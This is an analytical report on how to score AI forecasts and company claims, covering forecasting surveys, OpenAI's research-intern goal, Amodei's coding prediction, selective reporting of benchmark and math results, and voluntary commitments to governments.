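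The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters were also less optimistic, and less wrong, about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The experts had expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

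The tournament also included a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the other participants. But the typical expert or superforecaster failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

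Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a larger group every month. According to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, this group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, includes 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, among them computer scientists, economists and people from industry. Members of the public answer the same questions.

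In the survey of April and May 2026, panelists forecast how long METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks would be at the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low, and it will stay too low because the record can only rise.

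Other early results also show forecasters underestimating AI progress. Todd, who is on the panel, reports that the superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panelists expected. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. He ranks superforecasters and the public as having underestimated progress the most overall, with experts doing somewhat better. But most panelists have so far been right to expect little effect on employment and economic output.

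Forecasters have not always erred in the same direction, so raising every new forecast would not reliably correct for these errors. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that forecasters had underestimated test scores and overestimated economic indicators. In the 2025 survey, forecasters were roughly right about test scores and far too low on revenue.

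A good record on one kind of question may also be weak evidence of skill on another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argued that people known for predicting AI well earned that reputation on technical questions, where extending a steady trend works, and that politics and the economy will increasingly decide what happens next. The paper's example is Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

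The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose views on the distant future to trust. It compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risks from AI, nuclear war and other threats by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

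## Dated predictions and goals from company leaders

Company leaders mostly make their predictions in interviews and livestreams, and often leave it unclear what would count as success, whereas forecasting surveys define each question and its deadline in advance. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set in October 2025 without defining it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, and people still disagree about whether he was right.

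### What OpenAI meant by a research intern

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026 and a "fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Chief executive Sam Altman called both dates "plausible" and warned that "we may be totally wrong". He later wrote on X that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

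In March 2026, Pachocki described a system for tasks "that would take a person a few days", The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. In April, a podcast host asked him how OpenAI would know when it had reached its goal. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he said that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work "mostly autonomously" or in how specific its instructions must be. He didn't give a number of hours or a success rate.

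On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the goal reached "according to our measurements" and included a definition.

| Date | Kind of work | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Work that "meaningfully" speeds up OpenAI's researchers | Not stated |
| March 2026 | Tasks that would take a person a few days | The user delegates the task |
| April 2026 | Specific technical ideas, such as a new way to run a test | "Mostly autonomously", for an unstated time |
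| September 2026 | "Well-defined" tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | "Under human direction" |

Pachocki had mentioned two parts of OpenAI's September definition, the few days and the specific tasks, months earlier. But the definition no longer includes speeding up researchers, although OpenAI wrote separately that many of its staff have the impression that agents are doing this. It also replaces April's "mostly autonomously" with "under human direction". The two can be compatible, because a human intern also works mostly alone on a task that a supervisor has set. But "under human direction" could equally describe work in which a researcher steps in every half hour, which "mostly autonomously" could not.

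The difference matters to outside forecasters. After OpenAI's announcement, FutureSearch estimated a 43% chance of a stricter milestone, which requires a system described as "autonomous". It chose that figure mainly because it was so unclear whether the announcement qualified.

The definition could have been settled in advance. In 2024 a user of Manifold, a site where people bet on future events with play money, asked when AI would manage "intern-level" machine-learning engineering. The question, *AI for AI 1*, lists mistakes the AI has to avoid, such as testing a model on the data used to train it, and skills it doesn't need, such as inventing new algorithms. The author allowed one month for changes to the criteria in response to feedback.

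### What OpenAI's evidence shows

Most of the evidence in OpenAI's post concerns how much its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the research organization's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that it also had much more computing power. Researchers were asking one another for technical help less often, and one team had stopped holding office hours.

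None of this shows that an agent can complete a task lasting several days. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a bad idea adds a full agent-workday to the total, and so do four agents that each spend two hours on small chores. Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the 3.1 figure may sound like three additional researchers. Kahn (2026) described it in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* as more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI had measured running time.

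The success rates are more directly relevant to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several difficulty levels. But agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

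Eight hours is one workday, but the definition covers tasks that take a few days. OpenAI wrote that the need for steering grows with task complexity, so longer tasks probably involved more interventions. In OpenAI's favor, the figure covers half a year in which its models were improving quickly, so the newest one may have needed much less help than the average suggests. The interventions also don't contradict "under human direction", and one brief correction in a seven-hour task might even be consistent with "mostly autonomously".

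To check the announcement, an outsider would need the success rate on tasks that take people at least two days, a description of those tasks, and details of the interventions, because telling an agent to carry on is very different from finding the bug that had stopped it.

OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could distort the success rate. Suppose agents attempted 100 multi-day tasks, and the classifier recorded 40 successes, 20 failures and 40 uncertain outcomes. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Someone who knows the work would have to check a random sample of the classifier's verdicts and its estimates of human time. OpenAI could allow this under a nondisclosure agreement, as it did when METR reviewed its fine-tuning tests.

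OpenAI may well have met its own definition. In July Noam Brown, one of its senior researchers, told the technology news site The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown is well placed to judge, but he has an interest in the answer. For now, a scorekeeper could most fairly record the goal as "reached, according to the company" and note that the published evidence doesn't establish whether the system works mostly on its own.

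The wording of OpenAI's 2028 goal is also already changing. In 2025 OpenAI spoke of a "fully automated" researcher, which Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took to mean an AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote of an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". A scorekeeper still has more than a year before the deadline to ask which version will count.

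### Amodei and 90% of the code

On March 10, 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei how AI would affect jobs. He answered that the world was not far from having AI "writing 90 percent of the code", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). "I think we'll be there in three to six months", he said, adding that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

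The deadline for the 90% prediction was therefore September 10, 2025. The twelve-month statement can't be scored because Amodei said only what "may" happen, which wouldn't be false if it didn't happen. Fortune (2025) included the "may" when it quoted the statement three days later, but a photo caption in the same article omitted it and reported Amodei as saying that AI would be writing all code within a year.

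After the deadline, Amodei repeatedly suggested that the prediction had come true. In October he told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". In early 2026, in Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei*, he said it had happened "at least at some places". He called the share of lines of code a "very weak criterion" and complained that people thought he had meant companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

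He is right about that misunderstanding. In March 2025 he said that programmers would still need to specify what a program should do, and that AI would make them more productive for as long as this lasted. But he misremembered when he made the prediction, telling Patel it was eight or nine months earlier when it was about eleven. Fortune (2026) misstated the window as six to nine months. Either error moves the deadline from September to around the end of 2025, when the prediction looked considerably better.

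The most careful outside assessment is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published about seven months after the prediction. It drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. Whether the prediction came true depends on whose code one counts, and on whether one counts only "merged" code, which a company has accepted into a shared code base, or also scripts that somebody runs once and throws away.

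| Reading of "the code" | Evidence | True by September 10, 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Code on some Anthropic teams | Redwood Research: around 90%, on a minority of teams | Probably |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Redwood Research: probably closer to 90% than 50%, but hard to measure | Unclear |
| All merged code at Anthropic | Redwood Research: about 50% | No |
| Code across the industry | Fortune: about 20% to 40% at most other businesses in January 2026 | No |

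Redwood Research estimated its 50% from conversations, and Fortune did not explain where its 20% to 40% came from. But the two "no" verdicts don't require precise figures. The share of merged code at Anthropic could have been 30 points higher than Redwood Research estimated and still have fallen short.

The most natural reading is that Amodei meant the whole industry, since he was answering a question about employment and said "the code" without mentioning Anthropic. On that reading he was far off. Redwood Research described applying the prediction only to Anthropic as charitable, and expected the company to reach 90% of merged code nine to 15 months after the prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026. If so, Amodei was wrong about his own company by three to nine months, which is a fairly small error in a forecast of a very large change.

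Fortune judged in January 2026 that the prediction was "largely true" at Anthropic. Its evidence was that Claude had written nearly all of one new product, Claude Cowork, but one product is a poor guide to all of a company's code. Redwood Research suggested that Anthropic publish the overall share of its code written by AI in a system card (the report that accompanies a new model) and explain how it measured it. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for certain projects at Meta, and specified that he didn't mean autocomplete. His prediction will be easier to resolve if Meta publishes similar information.

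Even if AI did write 90% of code, that would be weak evidence that engineers had become much more productive. Redwood Research guessed that the gain would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. A reader objected that good companies hold engineers responsible for the quality of the code they merge, and would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold.

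### Which statements get counted

In the same interview, Amodei also said Anthropic's models might reach the company's next safety level that year. Anthropic adopted the stricter level in 2025 as a precaution. He said he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. A scorekeeper who records only the coding prediction will get a different impression of Amodei from one who records all three.

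Lists of famous predictions tend to include mostly failures, while companies' own retrospectives tend to include mostly successes. Altman admitted in the October livestream that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before", but outsiders have no list of those goals to compare with OpenAI's long post about the one it reached. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing this goal in advance, since it could have mentioned the intern only if it worked.

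Arb Research, a research consultancy, dealt with this problem by choosing the people before looking for their predictions. It chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, science-fiction writers who had also written a great deal about the real future. The researchers searched the writers' nonfiction for predictions, judged whether each had come true and rated how difficult it had been to make. A prediction did not have to be famous or correct to be included. However, three famous writers are not a representative sample of futurists, and a search can miss predictions.

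jessicata, a user of the online forum LessWrong, works the other way round and collects individual predictions from many people. The 2025 edition of this yearly review describes its material as "a convenience sample", with a preference for specific, near-term predictions. It judged 11 predictions about 2025. Nine were false or mostly false, one was partially correct, and one was correct. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, who predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks.

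Eight of the nine failed predictions were too optimistic about AI. As jessicata pointed out, people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results, so these failures don't show that AI forecasters in general are too optimistic. Many forecasts in the AI 2025 survey were too low.

The individual verdicts are also open to dispute. jessicata marked Amodei's coding prediction "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. A commenter replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of the amount of code. jessicata answered that a simple script can produce any number of lines, and that code merged at big technology companies would be a better test. That test is sensible, but jessicata chose it after the deadline, which is also when Amodei narrowed his prediction to "some places". The verdict would probably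 have been the same either way.

A large part of the review avoids this problem because it lists, in the speakers' own words, predictions made in 2025 about 2026 and later years, before anyone knows the outcomes. Readers have found mistakes in the list. One noticed that jessicata had attached the date 2035 to an undated forecast, and jessicata replaced it.

For company leaders, the best method probably combines the two. A scorekeeper could include the chief executive and chief scientist of every large AI company, whether or not they are known for predictions, and go through all their long interviews, speeches and company posts from a given year. If that produces too many statements to judge, the scorekeeper could judge a random sample. The scorekeeper should also publish the number of predictions that were too vague to score. Websites now transcribe executives' interviews automatically, which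 makes collecting statements much easier, but the details of the transcripts need checking. The transcript of OpenAI's October 28 livestream is dated November 25, and an error of four weeks could change the verdict on a prediction about the next three months.

### The same forecast with a new date

In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", a prediction that jessicata marked "mostly false". In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". The deadline for that prediction is the end of 2026.

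Suppose an executive announces every January from 2023 to 2027 that robots will pass a certain test by the end of the year, and a robot finally passes in 2027. If each announcement counts as a separate forecast, the executive was right once in five attempts. If only the latest one counts, the executive has a perfect record, as will anyone who keeps repeating a forecast until it comes true. Counting all five separately is too harsh in one respect, because they express the same belief and the four misses reflect a single mistake. Counting every statement would exaggerate that mistake even more if the executive repeated each year's forecast in 40 interviews.

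A scorekeeper can reasonably keep one entry for each predicted event and add a line only when the speaker gives a new date. The scorekeeper then judges each line separately when its date arrives. The summary for the robots would be "one event, five dates, four missed, the first by four years". When averaging over many events, the scorekeeper can weight each event equally, so that nobody's record depends on how often they were interviewed.

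Relative dates make it easy to miss that a deadline has moved. "Two to three years away" sounds the same in 2025 as in 2027, so the scorekeeper should convert it to calendar dates when the speaker says it. Amodei's "two years, three years, maybe four" from March 2025 becomes March 2027 to March 2029, and that range doesn't change if he later repeats the forecast.

Changing a predicted date is often good, because withdrawing a forecast a year early gives people time to change their plans. The AI 2027 forecasters revised their dates every few months and gave their reasons, which is more useful than defending an old date until it expires. Scorekeepers should still judge the original forecast separately, but they should also record when the speaker changed it. Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research feared that, if this was wrong, the company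 would admit it late instead of revising the forecast during 2026.

### Whether a goal is a prediction or a commitment

OpenAI called the research intern a goal, but The Information called it a "very specific prediction". When a statement could be read as either a goal or a prediction, it is best to start with the speaker's own words.

In the October livestream, Altman was unusually careful to separate commitments from aspirations. OpenAI had "committed" to building a little over 30 gigawatts of computing infrastructure, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years. It also had an "aspiration" to build a factory that could add a gigawatt every week, but "we're not committing to this yet". Suppliers and investors who relied on these plans would have a legitimate complaint if OpenAI canceled some of the 30 gigawatts, but not if it dropped the factory.

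By this standard, OpenAI's research intern goal counts as a prediction. Altman warned that OpenAI might totally fail to meet it, so a failure would not break a promise. Recording a failure as a broken commitment would also give companies a reason to keep their goals secret. But a company has more influence over whether it meets its own goals than over most things it predicts. It can move staff onto the project as the deadline approaches, or choose an easier definition of success. Meeting a goal is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than correctly predicting what a competitor will do, and the scorekeeper should list goals separately from other predictions.

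A promise that comes with a goal should have its own entry. In the September post, OpenAI wrote that it planned to "continue being transparent" about its progress in automating AI research. OpenAI controls whether it publishes further reports, so a scorekeeper can record this as a commitment and check whether the next report includes the same measurements, even if they have become less flattering.

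Treating the 2028 goal as a commitment could also penalize caution. On the day OpenAI announced its research intern, Pachocki published an essay on the dangers of rapid AI progress. In it, Kahn reported, Pachocki hoped that "voluntary slowdowns" would become commonplace. If OpenAI slows its research for safety reasons and finishes its automated researcher in 2029, its prediction will have been wrong by a year, but it would be perverse to record the delay as a broken promise as well.

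## Capability results that companies choose to publish

A company that announces what its model can already do has usually run more tests than it reports, so it can advertise only the best results without saying anything false. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is a useful example because the company also disclosed how many problems its model had attempted.

### 372 problems out of about 4,000

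On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made partial progress on about 9% of them.

The rate is lower under stricter definitions of success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof.

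| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved or advanced | 372 | 9.3% |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete computer-checked proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Even the lowest of these rates is remarkable for open research problems. The successes show that the model can do original mathematics, but a mathematician who wants to use it on her own problem also needs to know the success rate. If her problem is like the ones OpenAI tried, there is about a nine in ten chance that the model will make no progress.

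She would also need the success rate to estimate the cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly converted to between $100 and $1,000. That average excludes failed attempts. If those used as much computing as the successful ones, OpenAI spent the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per success, or $1,100 to $11,000.

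Comparing rates is harder, because a company can raise its rate by choosing easier problems. Leech and colleagues noted that OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The model probably hadn't become worse, and a different choice of problems could easily explain the drop to 9%. A scorekeeper who treated 9% as worse than 45% would discourage companies from trying hard problems, or from disclosing that they had.

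The 4,000 is also a count of problems, not attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 9.6% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That makes heavy repetition less likely, although a successful prompt can follow several failed ones. At least one famous result did not follow the standard procedure. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spaced, and Leech and colleagues assumed it took far more than three hours of computing.

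### Earlier results with less information about failures

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in the summer, presented solutions to ten problems. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote, in a piece with the same title, that there was "no news" on how many other problems OpenAI had spent money on without finding a solution.

A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten, which would be a success rate of 2%. Because the 500 is only a rumor, a scorekeeper should record "ten solved, number tried unknown" and note that it has asked the company for the number.

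Even the published cost caused confusion. OpenAI wrote that the total number of tokens (chunks of text) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison took this to mean less than $2,000 per problem, which would allow a total nearly ten times as high.

In September OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids and one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million reward. This time it disclosed more about its other attempts. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had launched its agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others. Six of the seven were open, so this was one solution from at least six attempts. The disclosure hardly makes the proof less impressive, but it corrects the impression that OpenAI picked one famous problem and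 solved it.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Many of the October proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof has to spell out every step, and a program checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. If the proof passes, the theorem is correct as stated in Lean, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, because an error in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the collection. Some statements are fairly easy to check. The statement of the zeta function result, for example, is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mistake.

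Results without a Lean proof depend on human readers to check them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues". According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the three because one contained a single sign error and the other two relied on it. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs.

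Those 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts, but that counts only errors found within four days. Any further withdrawals could come in clusters, because some results depend on others. For example, the manuscript on a rational-number version of Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other new results in the collection, so a serious error in either could invalidate it too.

None of this checking can detect selective reporting, because a failed attempt leaves no proof to check. The Lean files would be the same whether the model had solved 372 problems out of 400 or out of 40,000.

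### What mathematicians asked OpenAI to disclose

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine prominent mathematicians, published advice for AI companies titled *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). AGMAI says it formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board, but that it is independent and its members are not paid for the work. More than 600 people had answered its survey about OpenAI's earlier announcement of many results without details.

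OpenAI said that it drew on the group's advice, and it followed part of it:

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The model's name | "An internal frontier model" |
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| Time taken and estimated cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours on average |
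| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems tried |
| Publication in a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on the website GitHub |

The 9% figure applies only to comparable problems. If the roughly 3,600 failures were mostly on much harder problems than the successes, the model would have a better than 9% chance of solving a typical problem from the easier group. AGMAI therefore also asked companies to explain how they chose the problems.

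Outsiders can't rerun the tests on an unreleased model, so they have to trust OpenAI's figure of 4,000. OpenAI could make a future figure easier to verify by giving an outside body the full list of problems before the model starts, or by publishing a hash of the list if it wanted to keep the problems secret until the end.

### OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath

Selective disclosure can also involve the conditions of a test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025, and it scored about 10%.

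The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests differed in at least three ways, including the model and the computing power used. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version of o3 on another benchmark, said the released version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said when announcing the company's result that it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means the model used far more computation on each problem than a customer would normally pay for.

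The problems were different too. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used an earlier edition with 180 problems, while its own test used 290. If the larger set included all of the smaller one, some of the gap must have come from the model, the computing power or the way each tester ran it. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, and a model that solved the same 45 again and none of the 110 new problems would still have scored 15.5%, well above 10%.

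OpenAI had mentioned the heavy use of computing, and TechCrunch pointed out in *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025) that OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score close to Epoch AI's later result. This was closer to selective emphasis than to concealment, but people used the higher number. AI Digest gave 24% as the starting level in its 2025 forecasting survey, and the best score rose by about 17 points from there during the year. Measured from the 10% that the public version of o3 achieved, the rise was about 31 points.

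### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many unreleased variants there and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

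Picking the highest score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that every variant truly deserves a rating of 1,300, but that luck in the voting typically moves a measured rating by about 15 points in either direction (a standard deviation of 15). The average rating of the best variant then depends on how many the company tests:

| Variants tested | Average rating of the highest scorer | Gain from luck |
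|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,308 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,317 | 17 |
| 10 | 1,323 | 23 |
| 27 | 1,330 | 30 |

If the company collected a completely new set of votes on the winning model, the model's average rating would go back to 1,300. A rival that tested only one model would be 30 points behind at launch, even though its model was just as good.

LMArena replied that its policy on testing before release had been public since 2024 and that this testing was open to all developers. It also said that it lists only models that companies release. It objected to a simulation in the paper that treated variants as having the same underlying quality, and compared this to assuming that the best three-point shooter in professional basketball is just the luckiest of many equal players.

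That objection is partly right. Companies test variants to find out which is better, and some of the winner's lead will usually be real. But luck still affects the ratings. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies' ratings differed by 17 points.

LMArena's other defense was that votes keep coming in after a release, which does reduce the problem. If the winner in the example received 3,000 votes in private and 12,000 afterwards, and the site counted them all equally, the 30 points gained by luck would shrink to about six. The inflation would be greatest in the first days, when a new model gets most of its publicity. A leaderboard could avoid this by counting only votes cast after launch. It could also list the number of tested variants beside the score.

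Llama 4 also had a simpler problem. Meta reached second place with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people could not download. The version they could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. The main error was in the name, because readers took one model's rating for another's.

### Who retests the models

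Independent testers can run different companies' models under the same conditions. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath and several other tests, and publishes its instructions to the models. Each model can run Python programs and use at most 1,000,000 tokens per question, so a company can't get a better score there by paying for more computing. Nearly all the problems are private, to keep the answers out of the models' training data. Readers can see twelve of the problems and records of how models tried to solve them.

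Epoch AI is not completely independent of OpenAI, one of the companies it tests. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. A company that has seen the problems could train on them, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI can look for signs of this by comparing a model's score on the problems OpenAI has with its score on the rest. A much higher score on the first group would be a warning sign, provided the two groups are equally difficult.

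Testers also need access to the model. In 2025 Epoch AI could not run its usual tests on xAI's Grok 4 Heavy because it had no programming interface. The tester had to use the public website, where the system kept searching the web and finding published solutions. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, xAI suggested running the ordinary Grok 4 several times and looking at the best answer instead. That is a reasonable approximation only if Grok 4 Heavy can recognize its best answer as well as the tester can.

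Artificial Analysis, a company that tests most of the major models, combines scores from several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. It earns money from subscriptions and from private testing for businesses, including AI companies. Its founders told the podcast Latent Space that nobody can pay for a place in the public rankings. They also said the company runs some tests through accounts not in its name, so a developer can't give it a better model than ordinary customers get. Mark Hulbert subscribed to newsletters anonymously for much the same reason. Anonymous testing doesn't work for models that are not on sale, such as the one behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

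Outsiders can still choose the questions for an unreleased model, which fixes the number of problems in advance. Scientific American reported that mathematicians set ten problems for a challenge called First Proof and withheld their solutions until a set date. A company that solved five of them could not present the result as five out of five. Epoch AI has also built a benchmark from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which it counted as still unsolved. Mathematicians who contribute to a separate collection of open problems, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, also rate how important a solution to their problem would be, which makes it harder for a company to present a minor result as a major one.

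### What a company should state with a score

Others can check a score if the company states the exact model version, the settings, the number of attempts and who ran the test. A checkable form of OpenAI's 2024 announcement might have read: "OpenAI ran an unreleased version of o3 on the 180 FrontierMath problems in the edition of November 26, 2024. The model solved 45, with the following token limit, tools and number of attempts per problem." Epoch AI could then have tested the released model under the same conditions.

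A company that reports the number of attempts should also explain how it used them. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem and makes eight independent attempts. If the company counts a problem as solved when any attempt is right, the model will score 57% on average. If the company scores only the first attempt, the average will be 10%. The higher figure is useful when wrong answers are easy to spot, as they are with Lean proofs, but it would mislead a customer who can't tell which of the eight answers is right. The company should also count the other variants it tested, as the Arena example shows.

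A record of who ran a test should also say who paid for it and who had seen the questions. A company's own result may be accurate, and for an unreleased model it may be the only one available. A scorekeeper can list it as "reported by the company" and add an independent result later, keeping both if they differ. If the company won't say how many attempts the model had, the scorekeeper can still record the score but shouldn't rank it against scores from models that had only one attempt.

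## Promises to governments: the White House and Seoul commitments

Promises to governments are harder to check than reported test scores, which outsiders can sometimes verify by rerunning the test, because most of the relevant conduct happens inside the company. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Nine companies signed both the White House and Seoul commitments.

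The Seoul commitments are much easier to score than the White House ones because signatories had to produce a particular document by a particular date. The White House commitments had no deadline and did not specify what would count as proof.

### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

In the three-page White House document, the companies promised to have people attack their models to find faults (known as red-teaming), share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and support the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The document doesn't specify how much red-teaming is enough or who would check that it had happened.

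*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text, for a total of 480 judgments. Seven indicators cover public reporting, for example, and two cover rewards for outside reports.

The seventh commitment is a good example of how much interpretation this takes. Its title promises research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". The text underneath commits companies "generally" to giving their trust and safety teams real power, doing research on AI safety, improving privacy, keeping children safe and managing the risks of AI. Wang and colleagues turned this into four questions:

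- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
- Does it take steps to advance privacy?
- Does it take steps to protect children?

There was no question about managing the risks of AI or about bias and discrimination. Adobe researches AI fairness, which fits the commitment's title well, but it got no point for this because Wang and colleagues did not consider it AI safety research.

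Each question also needs a standard for "yes", and the one for trust and safety teams was fairly strict. A company's documents had to identify such a team and indicate that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but it failed because the documents the scorers found did not mention a trust and safety team. The result may reflect what OpenAI calls its teams more than how much power they have.

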